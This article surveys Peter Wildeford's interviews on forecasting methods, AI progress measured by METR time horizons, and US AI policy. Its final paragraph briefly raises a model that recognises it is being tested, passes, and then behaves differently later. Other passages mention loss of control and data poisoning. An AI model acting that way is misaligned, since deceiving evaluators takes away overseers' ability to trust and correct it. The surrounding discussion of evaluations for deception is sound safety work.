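# Peter Wildeford's interviews on AI forecasting and AI policy

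## Wildeford's roles, the interviews and the case for numerical forecasts

Peter Wildeford is an American forecaster who works on artificial intelligence (AI) policy in Washington. He uses "forecast" to mean a stated probability, date or number for a future event, precise enough to score later. Between 2022 and 2026 he argued on podcasts and television that public debate needs more forecasts of this kind. In the same appearances he discussed how fast he expects AI to advance, what the US government should prepare for, and whether the United States should let China have advanced AI chips. His argument about forecasting comes first here because much of his credibility on AI comes from his record of predicting other things.

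Wildeford started out as a data scientist, spending five years at companies including DataRobot, Avant and Clearcover. By the time of Clearer Thinking's *Forecasting the things that matter (with Peter Wildeford)* (2022), he was co-CEO of Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit that does research for foundations and policymakers on animal welfare, global health and long-term risks. He later co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. In June 2025 he was its Chief Advisory Executive and sat on the board of Metaculus, a website where people post probabilities on future events and earn points for accuracy, without betting money. By April 2026 he was Head of Policy at the AI Policy Network, which seeks bipartisan support for US policies to prepare for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In MATS's *Peter Wildeford*,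 a mentor's profile for a research fellowship, he describes the network's work as advocacy, so by the later interviews he was promoting policies as well as making forecasts.

His audiences changed along with his jobs. Spencer Greenberg, the mathematician who hosts Clearer Thinking, interviewed him about the theory of forecasting. In 2025 Robert de Neufville interviewed him about AI progress, and he explained forecasting to people who follow US policy in an interview for the Center for AI Policy. That December he debated chip exports in Cognitive Revolution's *AI 2025 → 2026 Live Show* and appeared in a *Daily Show* segment, which MartinBerlin (2025) shared on an online forum in the post *Peter Wildeford featured on the Daily Show about the risks from AI*. In April 2026 he appeared in the Future of Life Institute's *Why AI Is Not a Normal Technology*. He was also a guest on the podcast *Odds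 and Ends* in September 2023 and February 2026, and MATS lists an appearance on *Good Morning America* without giving a date.

| Date | Programme and host | Audience | Subject | Written record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Clearer Thinking; Spencer Greenberg | General | Expertise, prediction markets, scoring, research methods | Full transcript |
| March 2025 | *Telling the Future*; Robert de Neufville | People interested in forecasting | AI progress | Episode listing only |
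| June 2025 | Center for AI Policy Podcast; Jakub Kraus | US policy | Forecasting in government, AI risks and trends | Machine-made transcript with human oversight |
| December 2025 | *The Daily Show*; Ronny Chieng | Television viewers | Risks from AI | Forum discussion of the video |
| December 2025 | Cognitive Revolution; Nathan Labenz and a co-host | People who build with AI | Chip exports, outlook for 2026 | Transcript |
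| April 2026 | Future of Life Institute Podcast; Gus Docker | People who follow AI risk | AI forecasting, the economy, security | Show notes and chapter list only |

### Track record against prestige

Greenberg published his interview on 22 October 2022 but recorded it when the Omicron variant of Covid-19 was new, so the figures Wildeford gave about himself date from late 2021.

Wildeford proposed that people decide whom to trust by track record, the scored history of someone's past forecasts, and much less by degrees or television appearances. He asked Greenberg to compare a Harvard graduate whose last five statements were all wrong with someone who never went to college and whose last five predictions all came true. He had in mind people who comment on politics and geopolitics, who face few consequences for their errors, and he did not want forecasters to replace doctors. He saw this approach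 working best on Covid-19, and Greenberg mentioned Youyang Gu, a data scientist with no background in epidemiology, who built a model of the pandemic, scored it against events and revised it. Wildeford said it outperformed many prominent forecasts for a long time, including the model the US government was using. Greenberg added that the other models later caught up.

Greenberg picked Gu's case after the results were in, so it shows that an outsider can win but not how often outsiders do. The Harvard comparison has a similar weakness. Someone who guesses at random on five yes-or-no questions gets them all right one time in 32, so about 31 of a thousand guessing pundits would have perfect records. The idea only works with long records, as Wildeford says later in the interview.

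The work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring political experts' predictions, offers broader support. Wildeford told the Center for AI Policy that Tetlock found many of them "no better than chance", so that a coin would have done as well. Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports a similar but more qualified result. He gathered forecasts from 284 experts, mostly on questions with three possible outcomes, so the benchmark for chance was a third for each outcome rather than a coin toss. The average expert did roughly as well as that benchmark and worse than simple formulas that extended recent trends. Experts who explained most things through one big idea did worst, while those who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves beat chance by a modest margin, so Wildeford's "many" is fair. Tetlock also found that better-known experts tended to be less accurate,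 which supports Wildeford's case against prestige more directly than the line about chance does.

### Vague words and the work of being precise

Forecasters can't build a track record from statements that can't be marked right or wrong. Wildeford's example is the Bay of Pigs, the failed US-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the plan a "fair chance" of success. On Center for AI Policy's podcast, Wildeford said that they meant less than even odds, but President Kennedy thought they meant better odds than that. Greenberg pointed to survey results showing that people roughly agree on what "almost certainly" means but read "improbable" as anything from about 1% to 50%.

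Wildeford's remedy is to give a specific percentage and fixed criteria with a date. His example was that by the end of 2025, 20% of taxi rides will take place in driverless cars. This meets only the second requirement, because the 20% is a share of rides and he attached no probability to the forecast. A scorable version would be "a 30% chance that at least 20% of taxi rides are driverless by the end of 2025".

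Writing the criteria for a forecast is often harder than choosing the number. Wildeford wanted to know whether Omicron would be a "big deal" and had to settle for substitutes, such as whether the United States would pass 200,000 cases a week. A case count can be checked, but he admitted that it might not track what he cared about. Even careful wording leaves gaps. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* gives the example of a contract on whether Iran's leader would be out of power, and the problem of how to resolve it if he misses a key meeting because he is stuck in a lift. At Kalshi, a US exchange for such contracts, a staff member decides such cases. At its rival Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency vote on them.

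### Where the skill comes from

Wildeford says there is nothing magic about forecasting. He compares it to football: play, film the game, watch what went wrong, drill, play again. He called his own first year atrocious. Scoring himself also exposed a specific fault. The ranges that he thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer contained it about 70% of the time, so he learned to widen them. He credits Tetlock with the further finding that practised forecasters can beat specialists even in unfamiliar fields, because specialists seldom practise turning what they know into a number. (He prefers to put the two in one team.)

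He gave a humbler account in September 2025 to Polymarket's newsletter, in an interview that Bayesian Fox (2025) summarised. When Israel attacked Iran, he consulted three people with good records on the Middle East and looked for what their views had in common. "I add very little of my own value in my forecasting," he said. The two accounts are compatible if the practised skill is largely knowing whose judgement to average and how to weigh it. Even so, his record is partly evidence of how good his sources are, and he may not have equally good ones on every subject.

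### Prediction markets and Metaculus

Two kinds of website combine many people's guesses into one number. A prediction market sells contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 and trades at 20 cents, the price implies a 20% chance. Someone who thinks the chance is 25% expects to make 5 cents on each contract and will buy, which pushes the price up. On Metaculus, users post probabilities instead of trading contracts, and the site combines them. Wildeford calls this a "reputation market".

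He thinks the main advantage of a prediction market is that bad forecasters lose money and leave, whereas on Metaculus they can leave unnoticed. He recalled a question about Elon Musk that drew thousands of newcomers, whose poor forecasts skewed the displayed figure. Metaculus partly addressed this problem with a second forecast that gave more weight to users with good records. At the time, it withheld that forecast until a question closed so that nobody could copy it.

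Greenberg supplied most of the case against markets. A trade needs someone on the other side, so on an obscure question the price may reflect the opinion of a few people. Fees can also deter trades. In the example above, a fee of 5 cents wipes out the expected gain, so the trader leaves a price he believes is wrong. Long horizons distort prices the most. Suppose a contract pays $1 in ten years if an event happens, and every trader puts the chance at 50%. Its expected payout is 50 cents, but money that earns 5% a year grows by a factor of 1.63 over a decade, so the contract is worth about 31 cents today. A reader who treats the price as a probability would put the chance at 31%. Wildeford judged markets useful only one or two years ahead, which is a large part of why he valued Metaculus for questions about technology.

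Other problems have come up since that conversation. A Lowy Institute article notes that Polymarket and Kalshi quoted different odds on who would become Iran's Supreme Leader, a gap that traders in an efficient market would close. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Profiting from War* examined bets of at least $2,500 on events priced at 35% or less. More than half of those on military action paid off, which the group attributes to possible insiders. Inside knowledge can make a price more accurate, but honest traders then lose to people who may be leaking secrets. Money also gives bettors a motive to tamper with the evidence, and Wildeford did not account for this when he praised having money at stake in 2021. In WNYC's *How prediction markets have found their way into American politics*, Meghna Chakrabarti describes death threats against Emanuel Fabian, an Israeli journalist whose report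 on a missile attack had become the subject of bets.

### Scoring, and Greenberg's objections

Counting how often a forecaster is right does not work for probabilities, because a miss at 99% is a much worse error than a miss at 52%. Wildeford uses the Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

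Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. If such events happen 80% of the time, the average score is 0.16. Someone who believes the probability is 80% but says 95% should expect a worse score, about 0.18. Answering 50% to everything always scores 0.25. Wildeford's average was 0.159 when Greenberg interviewed him.

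He also checks his calibration, meaning whether the things he calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Greenberg pointed out that someone who answers 50% to every question in a balanced set of yes-or-no questions is perfectly calibrated but gives no useful information. The Brier score addresses this by rewarding forecasts that are confident as well as correct.

Neither measure deals with Greenberg's complaint that some people pick easy questions. Wildeford answered that forecasters facing hard questions should stay nearer to 50%, or decline to answer and then stop talking about the subject. That protects their calibration, but it does not make two people's scores comparable. A flawless forecaster will average a Brier score of about 0.05 on questions that are all 95% certain and 0.24 on questions that are all 60–40. Letting people decline makes comparison harder still, because they then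 answer different sets of questions. Wildeford conceded most of this and said he would hesitate to compare Brier scores except on very similar questions. Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective* reports that its author scored 0.20 in one tournament and 0.12 in another, and finished in the top 2% of both.

Greenberg also worried that probabilities let pundits escape blame, since one who said 70% can always point to the other 30%. Wildeford replied that pundits can be judged over many predictions. A weekly columnist who makes three predictions per column makes about 150 a year, and Wildeford would treat the first year as practice. He had logged 255 predictions of his own on Twitter since the start of 2021, of which 149 had resolved. A sample of 149 is large enough to reveal gross overconfidence but too small for fine distinctions. Spread over five levels of confidence,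 it leaves about 30 forecasts at each, and a perfectly calibrated person who says "70%" thirty times will usually see between 16 and 26 of them come true.

The choice of scoring rule matters most for rare disasters. Under a logarithmic rule, the penalty depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The penalty for being wrong at 99.99% is twice the penalty at 99%, and at 100% it is infinite. The Brier score is nearly the same at 99.99% and 99% (0.9998 and 0.98). Wildeford's brother had predicted with extreme confidence that the rioters of 6 January 2021 would not get into the Senate building. Wildeford said a logarithmic rule would have ended his brother's forecasting career over that one question. Greenberg replied that a ruinous penalty may be right for something like nuclear war. Wildeford had no firm view on the best rule but thought any reasonable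 one was better than none.

Wildeford had less to offer on questions that ask when something will happen. The programme's notes give the example of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Greenberg observed that dates lack the natural starting point of 50–50 that a two-way election has. Metaculus lets users draw a probability curve over time, and markets divide the future into periods, but both end in an open-ended "later than this". Giving every period an equal probability does not help, because the answer then depends on how someone divided the periods. With three dated periods and one for "later", "later" gets 25%, but if each dated period is split in two, it gets 14%. Wildeford called this an unsolved problem.

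Greenberg also distrusted large numerical models, because a doubtful choice on page 14 of an analysis can affect everything after it. Wildeford mostly agreed. A misplaced parenthesis had once made one of his results wrong by a factor of seven. He now prefers several small models that a reader can inspect and change, and he suggests treating a modeller's 90% range as a 70% or 80% range.

Greenberg's sharpest remark was that it was convenient for Wildeford, a good forecaster, to want people to trust good forecasters. Wildeford admitted that he was promoting himself and told listeners to check the record.

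### What the contest results are worth

The most public part of that record is an annual contest run by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. The blog's *Who Predicted 2023?* lists Wildeford as 20th in the 2022 contest and 12th in 2023. He came 12th again in 2024 and, according to the blog's *Open Thread 419*, first of 2,975 entrants in 2025. His 12th place in 2023 was in "Full Mode", which let entrants do research and consult other people's forecasts. He came 65th in "Blind Mode", which allowed neither, though both results put him around the 98th or 99th percentile.

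A single first place is weak evidence of skill. By Entropic Thoughts' count, only 32 yes-or-no questions in the 2025 contest reached a definite result, and with so few, luck can easily separate first place from fiftieth. Wildeford's four finishes in the top 20 are much harder to attribute to luck, and they are good evidence that he predicts the coming year's news better than nearly everyone else who enters such contests.

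They are weak evidence about AI over five or ten years. Metaculus, which hosts the contest, ranked the 2024 entrants on the forecasts they had standing on 21 January, so every question concerned the coming months. For 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Try The 2025 ACX/Metaculus Forecasting Contest* promised questions of broad interest and joked about leaving out "AI benchmark #44523". Tetlock found that expert accuracy fell towards chance at about five years. Long-range AI forecasts also tend to succeed or fail together, so ten of them are closer to one test than to ten independent tests. If progress is faster than Wildeford expects, for example, most of his dates will be too late.

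The method he uses in forecasting contests may even be wrong for forecasting AI. Bayesian Fox reports that he follows a rule of "nothing ever happens" and bets against dramatic predictions, because people overrate exciting but unlikely events. That is usually sound over a single year. But he predicts that something very large will happen with AI, so his AI forecasts need to be scored separately.

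## Predictions about AI progress and how they turned out

Wildeford's forecasts of AI progress rely heavily on the time horizon, a measurement from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a human professional.

### The METR time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation measures the 50% horizon of an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with little human input. METR pays professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then gives each task to the agent six times and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time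 at which that chance is 50%. It measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

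In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The same month, de Neufville headed his *Telling the Future* interview with Wildeford "I'm coming around to the maybe-lines-just-keep-going-up-indefinitely thing", presumably Wildeford's words. But when Jakub Kraus asked him in June what policymakers should know about METR's result, Wildeford began with its limits. He said that the tasks all involve software and are clearly defined and self-contained, and that an AI that fails often gets an error message it can use on its next attempt. Most work offers much less feedback, he said. For example, he wouldn't learn whether listeners liked the interview until it was too late to do better.

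He also warned against dismissing the result. Models kept succeeding at tasks that earlier ones had failed, and an AI that programs well enough might help build a stronger AI, which could start a runaway feedback loop.

### One or two days of work by the end of 2026

On Cognitive Revolution in December 2025, Wildeford put the horizon at about two hours. By the end of 2026, he thought, AI might be able to do "a day or two of human labor". He attached no probability, so by his own standards this is barely a forecast. It does have a quantity and a date, which is enough for a rough comparison. The arithmetic is:

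Later horizon = starting horizon × 2^(months elapsed ÷ doubling time in months)

| Doubling time | One year on, starting from 2 hours | One year on, starting from 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6.6 hours | 16 hours |
| 6 months | 8 hours | 20 hours |
| 4 months | 16 hours | 40 hours |
| 3.6 months | 20 hours | 50 hours |

Starting from two hours, a doubling every seven months would not reach one eight-hour working day within a year. Reaching one day would require a doubling every six months, and reaching two days would require one every four months, so Wildeford was allowing for faster progress than METR had first reported.

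His starting figure, which was close to METR's 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, soon went out of date. The hosts probably recorded the programme on about 17 or 18 December, since remarks on it mention a New York bill with a signing deadline that Saturday. On 19 December METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. Starting from five hours, even the old seven-month doubling trend reaches two working days by the end of 2026.

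Other forecasters were also too cautious. In January, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours. METR later estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and by March she thought her forecast was much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do, a problem it had already acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). In May it began to warn that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

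METR then added much longer tasks and published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leading models could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is two and a half to five times what Wildeford had suggested. Most of his error came from the starting point, because the pace he implied, a doubling every four to six months, would have given 20 to 40 hours if he had started from five.

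The 40-hour figure is rough. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. That would put the 40-hour figure anywhere from 17 to 92 hours, and even the low end is slightly more than two working days.

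The difficulty of multiplying the horizon by a given factor also depends on its starting length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks but climbs steadily beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If models had improved at a constant rate, the horizon should have grown more slowly after passing 30 minutes, but it grew faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January revision, put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, so growth had not slowed by November.

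Wildeford's caveat about feedback has been more accurate than his numerical prediction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks in METR's November results that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

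In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's figures on their internal AI use. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's comparison relies on horizons estimated from an index of other benchmarks, so the exact multiples are not very reliable. But METR itself says that its tasks resemble work for a new hire who knows nothing about the project, and Wildeford told Kraus to expect some gap of this kind.

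### Agents, and the test he set for 2025

In the same June 2025 interview, Wildeford called 2025 a "make-or-break year". No agent had yet managed to book him a hotel room. If agents could handle simple everyday chores by December, he would expect them to take on much more complex work within a few years. If they were still "kind of crap", he thought AI might take decades to affect jobs widely. He also wanted to see strong further gains in maths and science. Without them, he would expect progress to be slower or to require new inventions.

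The results were mixed. In December Wildeford admitted that his prediction that 2025 would be the year of the agent had not really come true. Agents that use a computer had produced less economic value than he expected, except in coding, where products such as Claude Code had become so good that he now rarely wrote code himself. AI had made large gains in maths competitions and on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult problems, although he thought it still fell short for professional mathematicians.

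By his own test, the disappointing agents should have moved him towards a timetable of decades. Instead he said he was "happy to just repeat that prediction" for 2026 and did not mention the slower timetable. That may have been reasonable. Suppose he had started with even odds on fast and slow progress, and thought useful everyday agents were 60% likely by December under fast progress and 20% likely under slow. Their absence would cut the chance of fast progress to 33%. If he also thought strong gains in maths were 90% likely under fast progress and 50% likely under slow, seeing them would raise it back to 47%. With some other numbers, he should have changed his mind a great deal. He gave no probabilities in June, so nobody can check whether he updated correctly. He could fairly count the success of coding agents as evidence, but he had not made it part of the test.

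Wildeford expected AI to use a computer at least as well as a person by the end of 2026. He thought even unreliable agents would be valuable, because one could fail four times, succeed on the fifth and report back. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 97% of the time. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest a smaller benefit. If a third of tasks always succeed, a third always fail and the rest have a 50% chance, five attempts raise the success rate from 50% to about 66%. The agent must also recognise which attempt worked, which is difficult in the low-feedback work he had warned about.

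Agents did take off in software and AI research in 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report on Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research, an early form of the feedback loop Wildeford had raised as a possibility. His prediction about everyday chores is harder to score because he never said which chores would count or how reliably an agent had to do them.

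He was more cautious about robots. Asked when he could have one at home to cook and do the laundry, he guessed the end of the 2030s. He recalled that in 2015 he had expected a driverless car "pretty soon".

### Revenue and falling costs

Wildeford's clearest error about 2025 was underestimating AI companies' revenue. He added up the projections that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had announced, because he thought the companies knew their business better than he did, but actual revenue was far higher. Nathan Labenz, one of the hosts, came closer on revenue, although Wildeford's predictions of benchmark scores were more accurate than Labenz's.

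Wildeford called his method "a really dumb prediction". He concluded that companies base their projections on conventional, backward-looking models because nobody would take them seriously if they assumed unprecedented growth. Labenz's co-host added that a finance chief who promises investors tenfold growth has to name the customers. Wildeford expected AI to improve faster than such models allowed, so his revenue forecast contradicted his view of the technology. The forecast also exposes a weakness in his habit of relying on well-informed people, since combining their figures doesn't help if they are all wrong in the same direction.

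He expected revenue to beat the projections again in 2026, but he gave no total. He reasoned that a company might pay $20,000 a month for something close to a remote worker, compared with $20 for a coding subscription. One year of revenue beating projections is weak evidence that official projections run low, especially since companies raising money have reasons to exaggerate. Comparing several years of projections with results would be a better way to decide how much to adjust them.

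The fall in costs also surprised Wildeford. The co-host cited a 390-fold improvement in cost within a year on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles, and Wildeford said he had not looked at that trend when making his 2025 forecasts. Cheaper AI helps explain how revenue could soar while benchmark scores rose less than Labenz expected, since people can afford to use far more of it.

### New paradigms

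Labenz asked for the odds that 2026 would bring a change as large as the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Wildeford said such changes come about twice a decade, so any one year has "at least a 10% chance". If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in a year is about 18% (1 − e^(−0.2)). That is consistent with his "at least", but the difference grows over three years, when a 10% annual chance becomes 27% and an 18% annual chance becomes 45%.

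Both figures are uncertain. Two events in ten years are consistent with a true yearly chance as low as 2% or as high as 50%. It is also unclear what counts as a paradigm. Wildeford's candidates were models that keep learning after release, models that reason in something other than English, and models that learn from a few examples.

A new paradigm does not necessarily speed up AI progress. In Wildeford's account, the gains from pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, began to fade just as reasoning models took off, and the trend continued. By contrast, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* argued in August 2025 that fully automating AI research before 2028 would probably require a breakthrough large enough to break the trend. The METR report that Mowshowitz summarises weakens that argument because it found no bottleneck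 that would stop the existing acceleration.

### When AI will match the best forecasters

In 2021 Wildeford wrote a question for Metaculus on when AI would forecast better than the site's human users. By June 2025 users gave even odds that this would happen by 2031. Wildeford agreed, and thought he might have little to add to AI forecasts after about that date.

He already relied on AI to read the news and identify the considerations on each side of a question. He judged it better than a typical person at forecasting and worse than a skilled one, because it tended to repeat conventional wisdom. If the press called something 50–50, the AI would too. His own best forecasts came from spotting what everyone else had missed. In a Metaculus contest in late 2024, professional forecasters had still beaten the best team of bots, but by too little to rule out luck.

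The 2031 date that Wildeford accepted for AI matching human forecasters soon looked late. In November 2025 Toby Shevlane, who builds the AI forecasting system Mantic, told de Neufville that within months it would "no longer be clear" that such systems were worse than human professionals. Shevlane has a product to promote, and matching professionals on ordinary contest questions would not show whether AI can find the overlooked answers that Wildeford values. Still, a tie in early 2026 would come five years early.

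### The "AI 2027" scenario

"AI 2027" is a detailed story, published in 2025 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human abilities. Wildeford told Kraus that critics are right to call it science fiction, but he admired it as "hard science fiction" that stays close to the technical evidence. He wanted governments to prepare for something broadly like it without treating it as a prediction.

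His main reason was that the story combines many claims. If ten independent claims are each 90% likely, all ten hold only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). With a hundred such claims, the chance is below one in 30,000. But the claims in "AI 2027", like those in other long-range AI forecasts, tend to be true or false together, so the chance that they all hold could be much higher than these figures. A story can also be wrong about many details and still be right about the pace of progress.

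Evidence from November 2026 is mixed on whether AI progress is keeping pace with the scenario. Mowshowitz estimates that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic by as much as the scenario predicted for several months later. Naam calculates that the tasks AI can complete with 80% reliability in the scenario are more than a hundred times as long as those OpenAI and Google see in their own work. Both can be right, since AI can speed up researchers considerably without finishing long projects alone.

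Wildeford told Kraus that AI would transform society "whether it takes years or decades", rather than offering a rival timetable. That range is so wide that almost no outcome could count against it. He defended it as honesty about the uncertainty and compared himself to a weather forecaster, though he gave no probabilities for years or decades, as forecasters do for rain.

### Neither a bubble nor a normal technology

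According to the Future of Life Institute's show notes for its April 2026 episode, Wildeford thinks AI is neither a bubble nor a normal technology. His reasons appear in the 2025 interviews.

On whether AI is a bubble, Wildeford told Labenz's co-host that heavy spending is rational for anyone who expects AI to become as powerful as he does. After Wildeford left the programme, Labenz objected that the technology could keep improving while customers switch easily between similar products and price wars wipe out profits. Investors can lose money on an invention that works, so evidence of AI's capabilities doesn't settle whether they have overpaid.

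Wildeford argued against calling AI normal because more companies adopt existing AI every month while AI itself keeps improving, and the two effects multiply. If twice as many companies use it and each gets twice as much out of it, the total effect is four times as large. He therefore doubted employment projections from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which assume that technology will change at its past pace. He suggested watching job openings, because companies may stop replacing departing employees long before they lay anyone off.

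Wildeford's first example was that there was much less need for translators, but Kraus replied that an economist had found US translator employment rising. Wildeford accepted that this was possible and added that cash machines had taken over much of bank tellers' work but made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and teller employment held up. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, where something gets cheaper and people use so much more of it that total spending on it, or the work involved, goes up.

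The outcome depends on how strongly demand responds. If AI lets each translator handle three times as much text, employment holds steady when demand triples, rises by a third when it quadruples, and falls by a third when it only doubles. This assumes that each job still needs a person for part of the work. Once AI can do the whole job, extra demand creates no extra work for people, and the bank teller example no longer applies.

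Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They reject the idea that AI is a separate species, and argue that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Wildeford told Kraus that AI would be "much more transformative than the internet", so he disagrees with them about how large the change will be. Their views on timing are closer, because his "years or decades" leaves room for AI to spread slowly through the economy.

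The growth in METR's time horizon during 2026 favours Wildeford's view, since few technologies improve eightfold on any measure in a year. But the results on judgement tasks suggest that many jobs still need a person for part of the work, which favours Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review, according to Newsroom America, that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

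## AI risks and how government should prepare

Wildeford's estimate of "years or decades" is too broad to give officials a date to plan around. In the same June 2025 interview, he told Jakub Kraus that government should prepare for several outcomes at once, much as people wear seat belts without expecting a crash.

### The risks and benefits he listed

Wildeford described "seven key challenges" without numbering them. He began with misuse. Attackers could use AI against the computers that run critical infrastructure, and terrorists could use it to build chemical or biological weapons, since an AI that tutors medical students can also tutor someone in virology. People could lose control of an AI that acts on its own. A hostile state such as China, Russia or North Korea could steal American systems or poison their data by planting bad examples in the material a model learns from. He also mentioned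 wars over AI, concentration of power, a corrupted society and a catch-all category of strategic surprises. At the end he added job losses, which he said could come even if AI worked well.

Wildeford put no probability on any of these risks, so an official could not use the list to decide what to fund first. He said government has to "walk and chew gum" and can't ignore five risks to concentrate on one, because even risks of 1% or 5% come true all the time. The arithmetic supports this if the risks are independent, since seven risks of 5% each give about a 30% chance that at least one happens (1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.30). But unlike seat belts, some precautions against AI are expensive, and without rough probabilities nobody can tell which are worth the price.

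Wildeford also described benefits because he didn't want to be a "negative Nancy". He said AI could help scientists discover medicines and materials, improve industry and logistics, and let individuals make things they now lack the money or skill to make. But he said people must stay free to choose for themselves, even when an algorithm would recommend something else. He rejected a "paternalistic utopia" in which AI systems run people's lives for their own good. He hoped everyone might have a wise AI adviser to explain the likely effects of their actions, and still be free to make mistakes.

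He didn't say how government would protect that freedom, and a law alone could hardly do it. Someone whose adviser is nearly always right may stop questioning the advice. The adviser then makes most of the decisions, even though the person still has the right to refuse.

### Fire engines and building codes

Wildeford compared AI to fire, which heats homes and also burns them down. He likened deliberate misuse to arson, and other failures to wildfires or microwave accidents. Government sends fire engines when a building is burning, and assesses risks and sets building codes so that fewer buildings catch fire, but it doesn't ban fire. To people who fear that any AI rules would make America lose its lead, he replied that building codes don't help China outcompete the United States at building apartments.

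IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), submitted after the White House science office asked for ideas, includes a one-bullet proposal for a Rapid Emerging Assessment Council for Threats (REACT). The White House would create the council, which could quickly convene experts from different disciplines across government, industry and academia to assess sudden or novel AI threats to critical infrastructure or national security. IAPS didn't list members, propose a budget, specify who would raise the alarm or give the council power to order a company to do anything. As described, REACT would mainly assess threats rather than respond to them.

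The IAPS paper *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, by Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, recommended that Congress require developers of advanced models to report dangerous capabilities to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. The bureau would sort the reports and pass them on. Specific agencies would then lead working groups of officials, companies and civil society organisations.

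The White House released its AI Action Plan in July 2025, and IAPS's *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* notes that it included several of the institute's priorities. The closest to REACT was a centre for sharing information about AI threats among operators of critical infrastructure. Under the plan, the Department of Homeland Security would also issue guidance on AI vulnerabilities. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at IAPS, welcomed both measures and said the institute had called for a "nervous system" of this kind. Such a system would help spread warnings, but it would not include a standing group of experts to interpret them.

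IAPS's submission is far more specific about the building code than Wildeford was. IAPS asked NIST, the US standards agency, to write standards for secure and reliable AI and for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. It wanted the National Security Agency to test what models can do in cyberattacks, and other agencies to test for nuclear, chemical and biological dangers. When Kraus asked Wildeford what the codes would be, he gave his list of risks. When Kraus asked what an imaginary government team of 50 to 500 people should forecast, Wildeford said that getting such a team was already the victory he wanted and that he hadn't thought much further.

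The comparison with building codes has a serious weakness, because those codes rest on centuries of fires. London required brick or stone houses after the fire of 1666, and engineers now know how fast timber burns. Nobody has comparable experience of a rogue AI, and IAPS itself called the science of evaluating AI "still in its infancy". AI also changes within months, while timber keeps burning the same way. Unlike a building, a model that knows it is being tested might pass and then act differently later. IAPS wanted evaluations to cover deception and situational awareness, which is a model's grasp of its own circumstances.

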